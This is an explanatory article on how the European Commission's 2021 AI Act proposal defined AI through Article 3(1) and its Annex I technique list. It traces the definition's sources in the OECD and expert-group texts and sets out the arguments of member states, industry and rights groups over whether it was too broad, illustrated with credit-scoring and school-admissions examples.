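# The definition of AI in the EU's 2021 AI Act proposal (Annex I) and the dispute over it

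## What the 2021 proposal defined as artificial intelligence

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is a European Union law that regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, presented the proposal on 21 April 2021. The final text appeared in July 2024, and the EU amended it in 2026. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the Act already applies in part and takes full effect in 2028. The Act is a regulation, and the Library of Congress (2021) explained that EU regulations apply directly in the member states without needing national laws to implement them. The same definition of AI therefore binds companies and authorities across the EU.

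The European Commission writes the proposal for a law like the AI Act. The European Parliament, which EU citizens elect, and the Council of the EU, where ministers of the member states sit, then each work out a position on it. The Council calls its position a general approach. The two negotiate a compromise text, and both must adopt it before it becomes law. The Parliament briefing *Artificial intelligence act* notes that they act on an equal footing. The definition of April 2021 was the Commission's opening text, and Parliament and the Council later replaced it.

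### Risk tiers and the place of the definition

The European Commission's *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2021) ties legal duties to what an AI system is for. Article 5 bans four practices: harmful subliminal manipulation, harmful exploitation of people who are vulnerable through age or disability, certain kinds of social scoring by public authorities, and, with exceptions, live biometric identification by police in public places.

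The proposal's main obligations apply to high-risk AI systems, the tier below the banned practices. A system is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product covered by the EU laws listed in Annex II, such as a lift, toy or medical device, and those laws require an outside body to check the product before sale. A system is also high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometric identification, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and the administration of justice.

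Some other systems, such as chatbots and deepfake generators, carry only a duty of transparency, meaning that people should know what they are dealing with. The proposal sets no mandatory requirements for the remaining systems that meet its definition of AI, though providers may follow the high-risk rules voluntarily. Schaake (2021), a former member of the European Parliament, pointed out in *The European Commission's Artificial Intelligence Act* that most existing AI systems would therefore escape the requirements.

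The definition still comes first, because every tier, including the bans, consists of rules about "AI systems". A public authority that scored its citizens with software outside the definition would not breach Article 5, although data protection law and other rules might still stop it. In its comments on the proposal, contained in the Council of the EU working paper *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), Denmark said the member states had to agree on the definition before they could meaningfully decide on the remaining articles.

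### Article 3(1), piece by piece

Article 3(1) defines an AI system as "software" that meets two conditions. Developers must have made it with "one or more of the techniques and approaches listed in Annex I". It must also be able, "for a given set of human-defined objectives", to produce "outputs such as content, predictions, recommendations, or decisions" capable of "influencing the environments they interact with".

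Under recital 6 of the preamble, an AI system can be standalone software or part of a product, so a program inside a medical scanner counts. Recitals guide interpretation but create no duties of their own. According to comments on the proposal in a Council of the EU working document, the word "software" might exclude AI systems made purely of hardware. One possible example is a chip whose circuits permanently fix how a neural network works.

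The technique condition defines AI with a technique list, which names the methods people use to build it. Two programs that behave identically could therefore be classified differently if only one was built with a listed method.

The output condition is a functional definition, based on what a system does, whatever method it uses. Its wording is close to the definition that the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted in 2019. "Human-defined objectives" are the goals people set, such as finding the fastest route or estimating a risk. The words "such as" leave the list of outputs open. The environment may be physical or digital, as recital 6 mentions, so a program could meet the condition by steering a robot arm or ranking posts in a feed. Because the article uses the verb "can", software with the required capacity meets the condition even if it has not yet influenced anything.

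Software had to meet both conditions, but in practice whether it qualified depended mostly on the technique list. A payroll program that multiplies hours by an hourly wage has an output that determines what people are paid, but plain multiplication is hard to place under any heading of the list. It is also hard to imagine a working program that uses a listed technique but has no qualifying output, because people build such programs to get predictions, recommendations or decisions.

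### The three entries of 2021 Annex I

Annex I of the Act now in force lists EU product legislation, which was in Annex II of the 2021 proposal. The techniques appear only in the proposal's Annex I, which Schaake reprints. That list has three entries.

The entry on machine learning covers programs that derive their rules from data. A spam filter, for example, learns which words indicate spam from thousands of emails that people have already sorted. The entry on logic- and knowledge-based approaches covers programs that reason with explicit facts and rules, usually written by people. The last entry covers statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation methods. These are varied methods that mainly share their use by engineers and analysts of every kind. The table lists the methods in the order of the annex.

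| Method | How it works | Everyday example | Also an ordinary tool of statistics or software engineering? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | Derives a rule from examples that carry the right answer | A spam filter | Yes, in its simpler forms, such as regression |
| Unsupervised learning | Finds groups or patterns in data without given answers | A shop groups customers by buying habits | Yes, as cluster analysis |
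| Reinforcement learning | Tries out actions and adjusts to rewards | A program learns a video game by playing for points | Seldom |
| Deep learning | Passes data through many layers of simple calculations and adjusts them during training | A phone recognises its owner's face | Seldom |
| Knowledge representation | Puts facts and relations into a form that software can process | A digital family tree | Yes, as data modelling |
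| Inductive (logic) programming | Derives programs or logical rules from examples | From known grandparents, a program derives the rule "parent of a parent" | Seldom |
| Knowledge bases | Store facts and rules on a subject | A pharmacy's file of drugs that clash | Yes, close to databases |
| Inference and deductive engines | Apply stored rules to facts and draw conclusions | Pharmacy software warns about two prescriptions | Yes, as business rule engines |
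| Symbolic reasoning | Manipulates symbols under formal rules | A maths app rearranges an equation | Yes, as computer algebra |
| Expert systems | Join a knowledge base to an inference engine to give specialist advice | A program asks about a broken boiler and names the likely fault | Sometimes, in diagnostic software |
| Statistical approaches | Estimate quantities and relations from data | A trend line through monthly sales | Yes |
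| Bayesian estimation | Starts from an initial probability and revises it in the light of evidence | Software updates the chance of an illness after a test | Yes |
| Search methods | Work through possible solutions until one fits | A route planner | Yes |
| Optimisation methods | Look for the best option within given limits | A courier firm plans its delivery rounds | Yes |

Some of these entries can involve very little calculation. Bayesian reasoning, for example, can be done in a single spreadsheet cell. Suppose one person in a hundred has an illness, and a test detects 90% of cases but wrongly flags 9% of healthy people. Among 10,000 people, the test flags 90 who are ill and 891 who are healthy, so a positive result raises the probability of illness from 1% to about 9%.

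The wording of the list broadens it further. The entries on machine learning and logic introduce their methods with "including", so these methods are examples. The last entry opens with "Statistical approaches" and adds no qualification. The annex sets no conditions on how complex the method is, whether the system keeps learning after release, or how far it acts without a human. Recital 6 mentions "varying levels of autonomy", but Article 3(1) does not make autonomy a condition. Every method in the last entry is a standard tool outside AI, so critics soon called the definition too broad.

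### Recital 6 and the power to change the list

The Commission explained the aims of the definition in recital 6, which EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2021)206* reproduces. The definition had to be clear enough to give legal certainty, so that a company could tell in advance whether the law applied to it, and flexible enough to cover future technology. The European Parliament summarised the aim as a single, future-proof definition. The proposal based the definition on "the key functional characteristics of the software", above all the ability to generate outputs for human-defined objectives, and added a list of techniques that the Commission would keep up to date.

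The recital and Article 3(1) do not quite match. In the recital, the list complements a functional definition, so its entries could be only examples. Article 3(1) makes the list a condition, so software with every functional characteristic in the recital would still fall outside the Act if its makers had used no listed technique. The list was meant to provide certainty, while flexibility had to come from the power to amend it.

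That power is in Article 4, which allows the Commission to amend 2021 Annex I by delegated act, a measure that changes specified parts of an EU law without a full legislative procedure. The Commission may do so only "to update that list to market and technological developments", and must work from "characteristics that are similar to the techniques and approaches listed therein". It could easily add a new way of training neural networks, but adding a method with nothing in common with the three entries would require new legislation, however capable the resulting software.

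The Commission's power also covers only the list in Annex I. Schaake describes it as a power to amend the definitions, but this is true only indirectly, because the Commission could not use it to change "software" or the output condition, which are in Article 3(1). It is less clear whether the Commission could have removed a technique from the list. Article 7 lets it update the list of high-risk uses in Annex III "by adding" systems, whereas Article 4 uses the broader word "amend". Read literally, "amend" permits deletions, but a test of similarity makes sense mainly for additions.

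Denmark doubted that the EU could delegate this decision. Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows the legislators to delegate only "non-essential elements" of a law, and lets them reserve the right to object to a delegated act or revoke the power. In its comments in the Council of the EU paper, Denmark called the definition a fundamental part of the proposal and asked the Council's legal service whether it could count as non-essential. The worry seems well founded, because a change to the list could bring a whole class of software under the Act, or remove it, without a vote on a new law.

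### A credit score under the test

Consider a bank that wants to know how likely a loan applicant is to default. It uses logistic regression, a statistical method decades older than the current wave of AI, which turns several facts about a person into a probability between 0 and 1. The formula is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

where p is the probability of default, e is the constant 2.718…, and z is a weighted sum of the facts. The bank takes the weights from its records of past loans: a computer looks for the values that make the defaults and repayments in those records most probable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the result is

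z = −3 + 0.8 × (missed payments in the past two years) + 4 × (debt as a share of yearly income).

An applicant with one missed payment and debts of 30% of yearly income has z = −3 + 0.8 + 1.2 = −1, which gives a default probability of about 27%. Without the missed payment, z is −1.8 and the probability is about 14%. If the bank refuses everyone above 20%, it refuses this applicant, but it would have approved the loan without the missed payment.

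The bank's formula runs as software. It meets the technique condition because it uses "Statistical approaches", and there is a good case that it also uses supervised learning, since its weights come from past loans with known outcomes. One technique is enough, so the bank does not have to settle which label is right. People at the bank set the objective, which is to estimate the risk of default. The output is a prediction, which becomes a decision when the software applies the 20% limit by itself. That decision influences the environment because it determines whether the applicant receives the money. The software is therefore an AI system under Article 3(1). If a clerk worked out the same formula with pencil and paper, the Act would not apply, because no software would be involved.

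An AI system's use then determines its risk tier. Under Article 6(2), a system is high-risk if it appears in Annex III, whose section on essential services includes systems that evaluate individuals' creditworthiness or establish their credit scores. The Commission explained in recital 37 of the EU Monitor text that such scores determine people's access to money and to services such as housing, electricity and telecommunications, and that they can perpetuate discrimination, for example on grounds of ethnic origin, disability or age. These reasons apply however advanced the scoring method is. The proposal exempts providers that are micro or small enterprises and put a scoring system into service for their own use.

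A larger bank that developed the model itself and put it into service for its own use would count as the provider and bear the full set of duties, even if it never sold the model. It would have to manage risks throughout the system's life, see to the quality of its data, keep technical documentation and logs, arrange for human oversight, and reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Before first using the system, it would also have to carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets these requirements. If the bank bought the model from another company and used it under that company's name, most of these duties would fall on the seller, and the bank would be what the proposal calls a user.

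The same bank might use regression to forecast how much cash its ATMs will need on a Friday. This would also be an AI system, because it uses the same technique and its output is a prediction. But Annex III does not list this use, so the bank would have no obligations for it under the high-risk rules.

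## The earlier definitions and the research behind the proposal

Most of the output condition in Article 3(1) is older than the AI Act. When the Commission drafted the proposal, it already had two recent definitions of AI, one from its own advisers and one from the OECD. Its science service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), had also surveyed how researchers, governments and companies define AI. The Commission built on the OECD text and tied it to a list of techniques, although its own staff had argued for a technology-neutral definition.

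### The expert group's definition

In 2018, the Commission set up the High-Level Expert Group on AI, with 52 members from universities, companies and civil society, to advise it on its AI strategy. The group started from a Commission paper of April 2018, which described AI as systems that "display intelligent behaviour" by analysing their environment and acting, with some autonomy, to achieve specific goals. The group's *A definition of AI* (2018) calls intelligence a vague concept and mostly uses rationality instead, meaning the ability to choose the best action for a goal with the resources available.

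The group's example is a system that cleans a floor. A camera takes a picture, which to the machine is only a string of zeros and ones. The system works out whether the floor is dirty, decides whether to clean it and, if so, sends a signal that starts the vacuum cleaner. The group's definition follows the same steps. People design a system and give it a complex goal, and the system perceives its environment, interprets the data, reasons about them and decides on the best action.

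The definition also lists the "approaches and techniques" of AI as a scientific discipline: machine learning, machine reasoning (which includes planning, knowledge representation, search and optimisation) and robotics. The Commission's advisers wrote this list more than two years before the 2021 Annex I, but their purpose was to explain the field to non-experts and settle how their own reports would use the term. They called their account "a very crude oversimplification". Under their definition, a system did not have to use a listed technique to count as AI.

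The group revised its text in 2019. Samoili, López Cobo and colleagues (2020) reproduce the new version in *AI Watch. Defining Artificial Intelligence*. It describes AI systems as "software (and possibly also hardware)" and adds that they can "either use symbolic rules or learn a numeric model". The group kept the paragraph on techniques, which *R&I enabling artificial intelligence* quotes. This definition would have been awkward to use as a legal test. The bank's credit model learns its numbers from data and its software picks an action, but it is hard to say whether estimating a default risk from two facts is a "complex goal".

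### From the OECD text to Article 3(1)

In May 2019, the OECD adopted a definition of an AI system as a "machine-based system" that works towards goals set by people and can make predictions, recommendations or decisions that affect "real or virtual environments". The definition also states that AI systems "are designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), the staff analysis that accompanied the proposal, quotes it in full.

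In a separate report, the OECD explained that such a system has sensors that collect data, an operational logic that turns the data into outputs, and actuators that act on the environment. The sensors and actuators can be people. At the bank, a clerk who types in an applicant's debts could be the sensor, and a colleague who refuses the loan could be the actuator. The OECD therefore required less of a system than the expert group, which described systems that perceive, interpret and choose the best action.

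The OECD also avoided the word "intelligence". Trincado Castán (2024), in *The legal concept of artificial intelligence*, sees this as a response to the difficulty of defining intelligence. He also notes that the United States put the OECD's 2019 definition into a 2020 law. The two definitions still have common roots. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) traces most regulatory definitions to a few sources, above all a 2019 OECD paper and a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. The expert group took its idea of rationality from the same textbook.

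Two further texts, a footnote in the impact assessment and a draft of the whole proposal, show the Commission's work on the OECD wording. The footnote sets out how the law "will" define AI. On 15 April 2021, six days before the official version appeared, Science|Business (2021) reported in *EU considers sweeping new AI rules, with fines if companies don’t comply* that the draft had leaked. According to Tech Monitor, the draft dated from January.

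| Element | OECD definition of 2019 | Footnote in the impact assessment | Leaked draft | Article 3(1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of thing | Machine-based system | Machine-based system | Software | Software |
| Method | Any | Any | One or more from an annex | One or more from 2021 Annex I |
| Goals | Human-defined objectives | Human-defined objectives | Human-defined objectives | Human-defined objectives |
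| Outputs | Predictions, recommendations or decisions | The same three, as examples | The same examples, plus content | The same examples, plus content |
| What the outputs influence | Real or virtual environments | Real or virtual environments | Real or virtual environments | The environments the system interacts with |
| Autonomy | Varying levels | Varying levels | Varying levels | No mention |
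| Automation | No mention | No mention | Outputs may partly or fully automate activities | No mention |

The impact assessment is dated 21 April 2021, like the proposal, but the definition in its footnote has no list of techniques and keeps the sentence on autonomy. The Commission evidently changed the definition without updating the footnote.

"Software" is narrower than "machine-based system" if it leaves out pure hardware, but the changes to the listed outputs widened the definition. In the footnote, Commission staff said they wanted to cover a broader range of outputs, such as deepfakes and other content. Article 3(1) listed content as an output more than a year before ChatGPT made text generators widely known.

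The lost sentence on autonomy would have excluded very little, because "varying levels" sets no minimum. It did give companies an argument that a program with no autonomy at all was not AI. Without it, they could point only to recital 6. The definition also dropped the leaked draft's clause on automation, but this did not change which systems the law covered. The clause stated only that a system's outputs "may serve to partially or fully automate certain activities", so software that automated nothing could still meet the draft's definition. The law firm Clifford Chance (2021), in *The European Commission's AI Regulation*, nevertheless described the definition as "scaled back" from the leaked draft because it no longer mentioned automation.

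### How AI Watch mapped the field

While the OECD and the expert group were defining AI for policy, the JRC needed an operational definition for AI Watch, its project to monitor the development, uptake and impact of AI in Europe. The definition was meant for searching and measuring rather than for imposing legal duties.

Samoili and colleagues began with 55 documents from 1955 to 2019: 29 policy and institutional reports, 23 research publications and 3 market reports. They found most of the definitions vague and closer to an ideal than to something a researcher could measure, but four features recurred: perceiving the environment, processing information, making decisions (including reasoning and learning) and pursuing given goals.

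The team then took the expert group's 2019 definition as its starting point, because it covered these features more fully than the others. The team considered the definition too technical for some uses, such as business surveys, and suggested simpler ones for those. A draft definition for an EU survey of companies combined a list of techniques, such as text mining and machine learning, with a functional description of what systems do with them. A list works well in a questionnaire because a company only has to recognise the tools it uses.

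The team then built a taxonomy, which divides the field into domains and subdomains. It compared the 55 documents with the subject headings of a large AI association and of leading AI conferences. It also ran a topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together, on more than 64,000 descriptions of industrial and research activities. The model found six themes, including machine learning, computer vision and robotics, and all six had a counterpart in the taxonomy.

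To find keywords, the researchers searched a database of scientific articles for "artificial intelligence" in 2005, 2009 and 2017, and identified 137 specialised journals. They then collected every article those journals had published in those years, whether or not it used the term. These 25,600 articles had 57,850 different keywords. The team made its first selection from the 300 most frequent keywords of each year, removed generic terms, and added words from company descriptions and the topic model. Outside experts then reviewed the list and pointed out gaps, and the team added areas such as knowledge representation and AI ethics.

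Some of the keywords are also used outside AI. A shop can cluster its customers with ordinary statistics, so a search for "clustering" would find many companies that have nothing to do with AI. The team therefore accepted terms such as "deep learning" and "face recognition" on their own as signs of an AI activity, but counted "clustering" and "classification" only where a core AI term also appeared. Annex I of the 2021 proposal has no such filter, although one mattered more in the law, where a false match could impose legal duties rather than miscount a company.

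The second edition, the Joint Research Centre's *AI Watch. Defining Artificial Intelligence 2.0*, appeared in October 2021, six months after the proposal. It added the proposal's legal definition and other recent documents to the collection. It also described other ways to classify AI: by algorithm family, by the cognitive abilities that systems reproduce, or by the functions they perform.

The JRC kept its operational definition because it still needed to mark the boundaries of the field it was monitoring. The legal definition would hardly have worked for this, because one can easily search a company database for "speech recognition" but not for "outputs influencing the environments they interact with". In a legal handbook, Aspen Digital likewise assumes that no single definition of AI is correct and that the choice depends on the context.

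### The taxonomy beside 2021 Annex I

The JRC's taxonomy has five core domains, which cover the technical field, and three "transversal" ones, which cut across it.

| JRC domain | Subdomains | Counterpart in 2021 Annex I |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning (core) | Knowledge representation; automated reasoning; common sense reasoning | Logic- and knowledge-based approaches |
| Planning (core) | Planning and scheduling; searching; optimisation | Search and optimisation methods |
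| Learning (core) | Machine learning | Machine learning approaches |
| Communication (core) | Natural language processing | None |
| Perception (core) | Computer vision; audio processing | None |
| Integration and interaction (transversal) | Multi-agent systems; robotics and automation; connected and automated vehicles | None |
| Services (transversal) | AI services | None |
| Ethics and philosophy (transversal) | AI ethics; philosophy of AI | None |

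Annex I of the 2021 proposal does not list perception and communication, but this leaves little of practical importance outside the law, because the annex lists methods and these are tasks. A program that recognises faces or translates speech would normally qualify because it uses machine learning, which the expert group had recommended for such problems.

The JRC taxonomy and the annex differ more on statistics. The JRC has no statistics subdomain and includes related terms only as keywords, mostly under machine learning, such as "statistical learning", "bayesian modelling" and "probabilistic model". These terms are part of AI research or closely related to it. The annex lists "Statistical approaches" without qualification, which also covers the methods of a polling firm or a national statistics office.

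The overlaps do not prove that the Commission copied the taxonomy. In the impact assessment, the Commission cites the JRC's first report only to support the point that the definition of AI is "highly contested". It also suggests a list of techniques there, but gives no source for the entries. The phrase "techniques and approaches" is closer to the expert group's text than to the JRC's, but it is too common to show where the Commission got it.

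### Why the Commission wanted a list

In the impact assessment, the European Commission compared several policy options, from a voluntary label for trustworthy AI to binding rules for every AI system. For both the label and the option closest to the eventual proposal, it wanted to build on the OECD's 2019 definition. It considered this definition technology-neutral, future-proof and broad enough to cover all the problematic uses it had identified. Sharing a definition with major trading partners would also make the EU's rules easier to reconcile with theirs.

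The Commission's staff rejected a technology-specific definition, such as one limited to machine learning, because it could distort markets and quickly become outdated. Suppose two companies sell software for ranking job applicants, one using a model that learned from past hiring and the other using rules its employees wrote by hand. A law limited to machine learning would burden only the first company, even if both products rejected the same people. The staff also believed that most AI systems were still rule-based, so such a law would have missed most of the field.

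Research the Commission ordered supports this reasoning. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) concluded in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* that the risks of AI depend heavily on context and specific use. If so, the method a system uses is a poor guide to the harm it may do.

The same impact assessment nevertheless suggests that the Commission might complement the broad definition with a list of specific approaches and techniques "to provide legal certainty". The staff expected the list to include cognitive robotics, which the final annex does not mention.

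In February 2020 the Commission published a White Paper, a document that puts policy ideas up for discussion before a law is proposed, and asked the public to comment. At least 11% of large companies and 5% of small and medium-sized firms called its definition of AI unclear. At least 11% of large companies and 10% of the smaller firms found it too broad, while 2% of large companies and none of the smaller firms found it too narrow. Civil society organisations tended to find it too narrow.

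These answers concerned an earlier definition, which described AI as consisting of "data" and "algorithms", so they do not show what respondents thought of Article 3(1) or the 2021 Annex I. Most of the figures are also minimums, so the remaining companies were not necessarily satisfied. Still, the answers show that businesses and civil society held opposing views on the definition before the Commission proposed any list.

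The arguments for neutrality and for a list are partly compatible. The staff had objected to a definition tied to one technology, but Annex I of the 2021 proposal covers many. A list of nearly every known method does little to favour any one of them, and the Commission could update it. *A European Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, a slide presentation on the proposal, combines a definition "as neutral as possible", to cover techniques not yet developed, with a list for legal certainty.

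But a new technique would still fall outside the law until the Commission or the legislators changed the list. Neutrality between existing methods also has a drawback, because the more methods the list includes, the less it helps a company tell AI from ordinary software. A shorter list would make that distinction clearer, but it would also bring back the market distortion that the staff wanted to avoid. In the impact assessment, the Commission rejected part of a wider definition from the European Parliament as too broad, because it would have covered any technology able to detect and process "other data".

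Experts raised the problem as soon as the draft leaked. Tomasz Zalewski, a partner at the law firm Bird & Bird, told Tech Monitor that the draft ignored the work of the expert group and the OECD, whose definitions could withstand technological change because they did not describe technologies. His criticism was only half fair, since most of the draft's wording came from the OECD. Virginia Dignum, a professor of AI at Umeå University, feared that the vague definition would let companies get around the bans, and wanted the law to focus on "properties or possible results, rather than on techniques". She knew the Commission's preparatory work well, having been a member of the expert group and commented on the JRC's first report.

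## Too broad or too narrow: the arguments tested

Zalewski and Dignum objected to defining AI by technique. After the official proposal appeared, the dispute was mostly about how much software the listed techniques would bring under the Act. Industry and many governments thought they would bring in far too much, while civil society groups and several academics wanted to keep the definition broad.

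### The argument that the definition covers nearly everything

The critics' argument has three premises: most software uses a technique listed in the 2021 Annex I, the output condition excludes almost nothing, and falling under the Act costs money. *More Than Meets The AI* (Barczentewicz and Mueller, 2021) develops this argument most fully. Mikołaj Barczentewicz teaches law at the University of Surrey. Benjamin Mueller worked for the report's publisher, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that promotes policies favourable to data-driven innovation.

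They asked what software is not ultimately "logic or knowledge-based", and noted that even a basic linear regression meets the technique condition. They called the output condition almost meaningless because it seemed to exclude only software that people did not design or that produces no output. They were nearly right about the output condition, but they overstated how much software the listed techniques cover. The payroll program follows logic, as every program does, but that hardly means it uses a "logic-based approach" as AI researchers use the term.

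The annex gives no test for telling which logic-based approaches belong to AI, and Portugal explained why in its comments to the Council of the EU. The annex's title mentions AI techniques, but reading "logic-based approaches" as only those that belong to AI would be circular, because the proposal defines AI by referring to the same list.

DIGITALEUROPE (2021), an industry association whose members would bear many of the duties, also found the definition "too wide". It supported the focus on high-risk uses but objected that companies would have to check software that nobody had considered AI. It suggested covering only techniques that might pose a high risk, for example because they keep evolving. This would have moved part of the risk assessment into the definition. Even after the Commission's wording changed, Grady (2023), in *The AI Act Should Be Technology Neutral*, still wanted a definition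 limited to specific approaches that create significant challenges.

Governments made similar criticisms in autumn 2021. The Council of the EU collected the comments of 17 member states in one document, and Ireland's are in another. At least twelve states found the definition too broad or feared that it might be. The table gives eight of their positions.

| Member state | Objection | What it wanted |
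|---|---|---|
| Austria | Covers almost any modern software | Pointed to the Commission's earlier wording on "intelligent behaviour" |
| Czechia | Covers simple systems with fixed rules, and regressions, which pose less risk | The expert group's 2019 definition |
| Denmark | Covers statistical systems that have existed for decades | A condition on autonomy, and a recital excluding codified rules |
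| Estonia | Covers all data analytics and much ordinary IT | Only the more complicated uses of machine learning and deep learning |
| France | Too broad | Possibly no entry on logic- and knowledge-based approaches |
| Ireland | Could capture ordinary automated processes and hamper innovation | More weight on trained models and task-oriented knowledge |
| Netherlands | Together with broad high-risk areas, could burden systems with minimal risk | Only systems whose characteristics justify the extra rules |
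| Poland | Statistical techniques belong to data science, not AI | No statistical techniques |

Slovakia asked for a real example of an AI system that used only the techniques in the annex's last entry, on statistics, search and optimisation, and doubted that one existed.

Governments also had their own interests, because their agencies would be users and sometimes providers of these systems. Sweden warned that the definition would seriously affect law enforcement's ability to develop and use simple information systems. Belgium mentioned police search engines and its immigration office. It also pointed out that randomised medical trials use "statistical approaches", although few people would call them AI.

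### Where the cost figures come from

Barczentewicz and Mueller cited an estimate that the Act would cost the European economy more than €30 billion over five years. They also cited an estimate that a company with none of the systems needed for a conformity assessment would spend up to €400,000 setting them up. Both figures come from a report Mueller wrote for the same think tank in July 2021, so the later paper does not confirm them independently.

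The Commission and several academics replied that the estimate applied the costs of high-risk systems too widely, because only 10% of AI systems would be high-risk. Barczentewicz and Mueller answered with a passage from a study written for the Commission, in which Renda, Arroyo and colleagues had assumed the 10% as a share of AI *investment* and described the actual proportion as unknown. The figure was therefore weak evidence about the number of systems, and neither side had measured how much software the high-risk rules would cover.

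Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, gives a lower figure in *From Definition to Regulation*, her chapter in von Ungern-Sternberg's *Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Rights* (2025). She recalls that her co-author Meeri Haataja, who had run software companies, calculated a cost of roughly €80,000 to €200,000, depending on the company.

A broader definition raises these costs mainly when it takes in simple programs used for hiring, lending, school admissions and other listed purposes. Adding a million video games would create almost no high-risk costs, because the Act does not treat games as high-risk.

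### The school's spreadsheet macro

Barczentewicz and Mueller's best example is a macro, a small program inside a spreadsheet, that a school writes to help with admissions. It compares an applicant's postcode with a column of postcodes and reports whether the child lives in the catchment area.

The macro is software, and its output helps decide who gets a place. It is less certain whether the macro uses a listed technique. Barczentewicz and Mueller call it a simple expert system, and one can describe the column of postcodes as a knowledge base and the comparison as an inference. A computer scientist might call it just a lookup, but the annex sets no minimum complexity, so a cautious school would have to assume that the macro qualifies.

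Defenders of a broad definition reply that the Act imposes its main duties only on risky uses. In *What's in a Name?*, an explainer for the Brussels think tank CEPS, Renda and Engler (2023) stress that a system can fall under the definition without having to meet any requirements. Irina Orssich, who took part in the final negotiations, writes in the von Ungern-Sternberg volume that the final Act places no additional obligations on the vast majority of AI systems.

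This is a good answer for most software. The bank's cash forecast for its ATMs, for instance, is exempt from the duties placed on high-risk systems. But a company still bears the cost of working out which rules apply to its software, and Barczentewicz and Mueller add that a prudent one would prepare for the Commission to extend the list of high-risk uses.

The reply fails for the macro because Annex III lists systems for "determining access" to educational institutions, and the proposal makes no exception for simple or preparatory tools. The exemption for small providers covers credit scoring, so it does not help a school. The school would need documentation, logs and a conformity assessment, as the larger bank would for its credit model. *EU's Compromise AI Legislation Remains Fundamentally Flawed* (Barczentewicz, 2022) also mentions a quality management system, an EU declaration of conformity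 and an entry in the EU database of high-risk systems.

The school could do the assessment itself, and documenting a comparison of two columns should not take long. But a quality management system is a heavy requirement for a task that a clerk could do with a printed list.

The other examples in the 2021 paper are less convincing. A recruitment website that tells applicants they lack a required licence probably falls under the high-risk rules, because Annex III covers the screening of applications. But Barczentewicz and Mueller also count as high-risk a tool that helps a bank's call-centre staff find customer files, because it relates to financial services. In that field the annex covers assessing creditworthiness, which the tool does not do. Their chatbot that guides citizens around a government website does not decide who receives a benefit either. These two examples overstate the reach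 of both the definition and Annex III.

Barczentewicz and Mueller proposed two ways to narrow the definition. One was to cover only machine learning whose workings people cannot understand. This would exclude the macro, but it would also exclude the bank's credit formula, because anyone can read its three numbers, even though the bank uses it to refuse people loans. The other was to define AI by what a system can do, for instance whether it can make decisions on its own that affect users' "physical welfare", which refusing a loan would hardly do.

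### Harm from simple systems

On 23 November 2021, the digital rights groups Access Now and AlgorithmWatch responded to the governments that wanted a narrower definition. In Access Now's *EU policy makers* (2021), they argued that a system's impact on people matters, not the technology behind it. Public authorities were already using simple automated systems to manage welfare payments and training for the unemployed, and companies were using them to score people's creditworthiness. The groups wanted the Act to cover every "highly consequential, software-based automated system".

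They also used the reply about risky uses to argue for a broad definition. Because the Act already limits its main duties to a short list of uses, they reasoned, it can work only if the definition covers all the software used for those purposes. Otherwise, whether those duties applied to a system would also depend on a second test unrelated to harm.

The statement gives no example of a simple system harming someone, but such cases exist. Renda and Engler mention that computer programs showed racial and gender bias as early as the 1970s. One program from that period screened applicants to St George's Hospital Medical School in London. A staff member had written it to reproduce the choices of the school's human selectors, and it gave lower scores to women and people with non-European names. In 1988, Britain's Commission for Racial Equality found that the school had discriminated.

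The program did the same kind of job as the catchment macro and probably needed no technique that Estonia would have recognised as AI, so it counts against exempting all simple software. It is weaker evidence that an AI law is necessary, because the authorities dealt with it under ordinary discrimination law. But they acted only after the school had used the program for years, whereas the proposal's duties apply before first use.

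Renda and Engler argue that if nobody explains a decision, a linear regression is as opaque to the person affected as a neural network, and that one wrong entry in a person's data can cause harm in even the most basic automated process. They accept that complex systems may make such problems more frequent or harder to correct.

They also doubt that a law could separate machine learning from ordinary rules. Machine learning is a way of producing a model, and the finished model can look like any other formula. Once the bank has calculated the model's weights, a programmer can type them into a few lines of code that no longer learn. If the Act covered only machine learning, developers could escape it by rewriting their models this way. Legislators could close this gap by defining AI by how the provider developed it, as Article 3(1) does, but inspectors would then need evidence of the system's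 history.

Bryson made a related argument in *Europe Is in Danger of Using the Wrong Definition of AI*, published in Wired on 2 March 2022. She wrote the essay after a 90-minute phone argument with a German official, who insisted that machine learning was different from regular computer science. She agreed, but thought the difference irrelevant. In her 2025 chapter, she writes that a person who is refused a loan deserves an explanation even if the lender built its system from "clockwork and hamsters". Developers who use simple methods should find it easy to show that they acted responsibly.

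Hertie School's *Joanna Bryson comments on potential implications of AI definition* reports that Bryson also warned in her essay that a badly drawn definition might push companies and governments towards "the second-best system. Or third." The school presents this as a danger of defining AI too broadly, which fits poorly with her call for a simple, broad definition. A narrow definition carries the same danger, as the Commission's staff recognised when they rejected a law limited to machine learning. Under such a law, an employer might choose hand-written rules because they were exempt, even if they selected worse candidates. Access Now and AlgorithmWatch likewise feared that a narrow definition would discourage the use of newer methods.

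A very broad definition largely avoids this within software, but could still lead the school to return to its printed list. Barczentewicz and Mueller expected parts of the economy to keep "low-tech solutions" for this reason. They agreed with their opponents that technique was the wrong target. If unfair hiring is the concern, they wrote, the law should oversee hiring whether or not firms use AI. But they wanted narrower laws on specific problems, while the campaigners wanted the AI Act to cover more software.

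### Complaints that the text was too narrow

Some of the governments that wanted fewer techniques in the definition also thought that other parts of it left too much out. In its comments to the Council of the EU, Italy objected that "software" excludes pure hardware, such as a specialised chip that carries out biometric recognition. Spain preferred "machine-based system" so that the definition would cover future hardware such as neuromorphic chips, which imitate the structure of the brain. Czechia and Poland also wanted it to cover more than software. This complaint was easy to meet, and it was sound because a chip and a program that do the same job pose the same risk.

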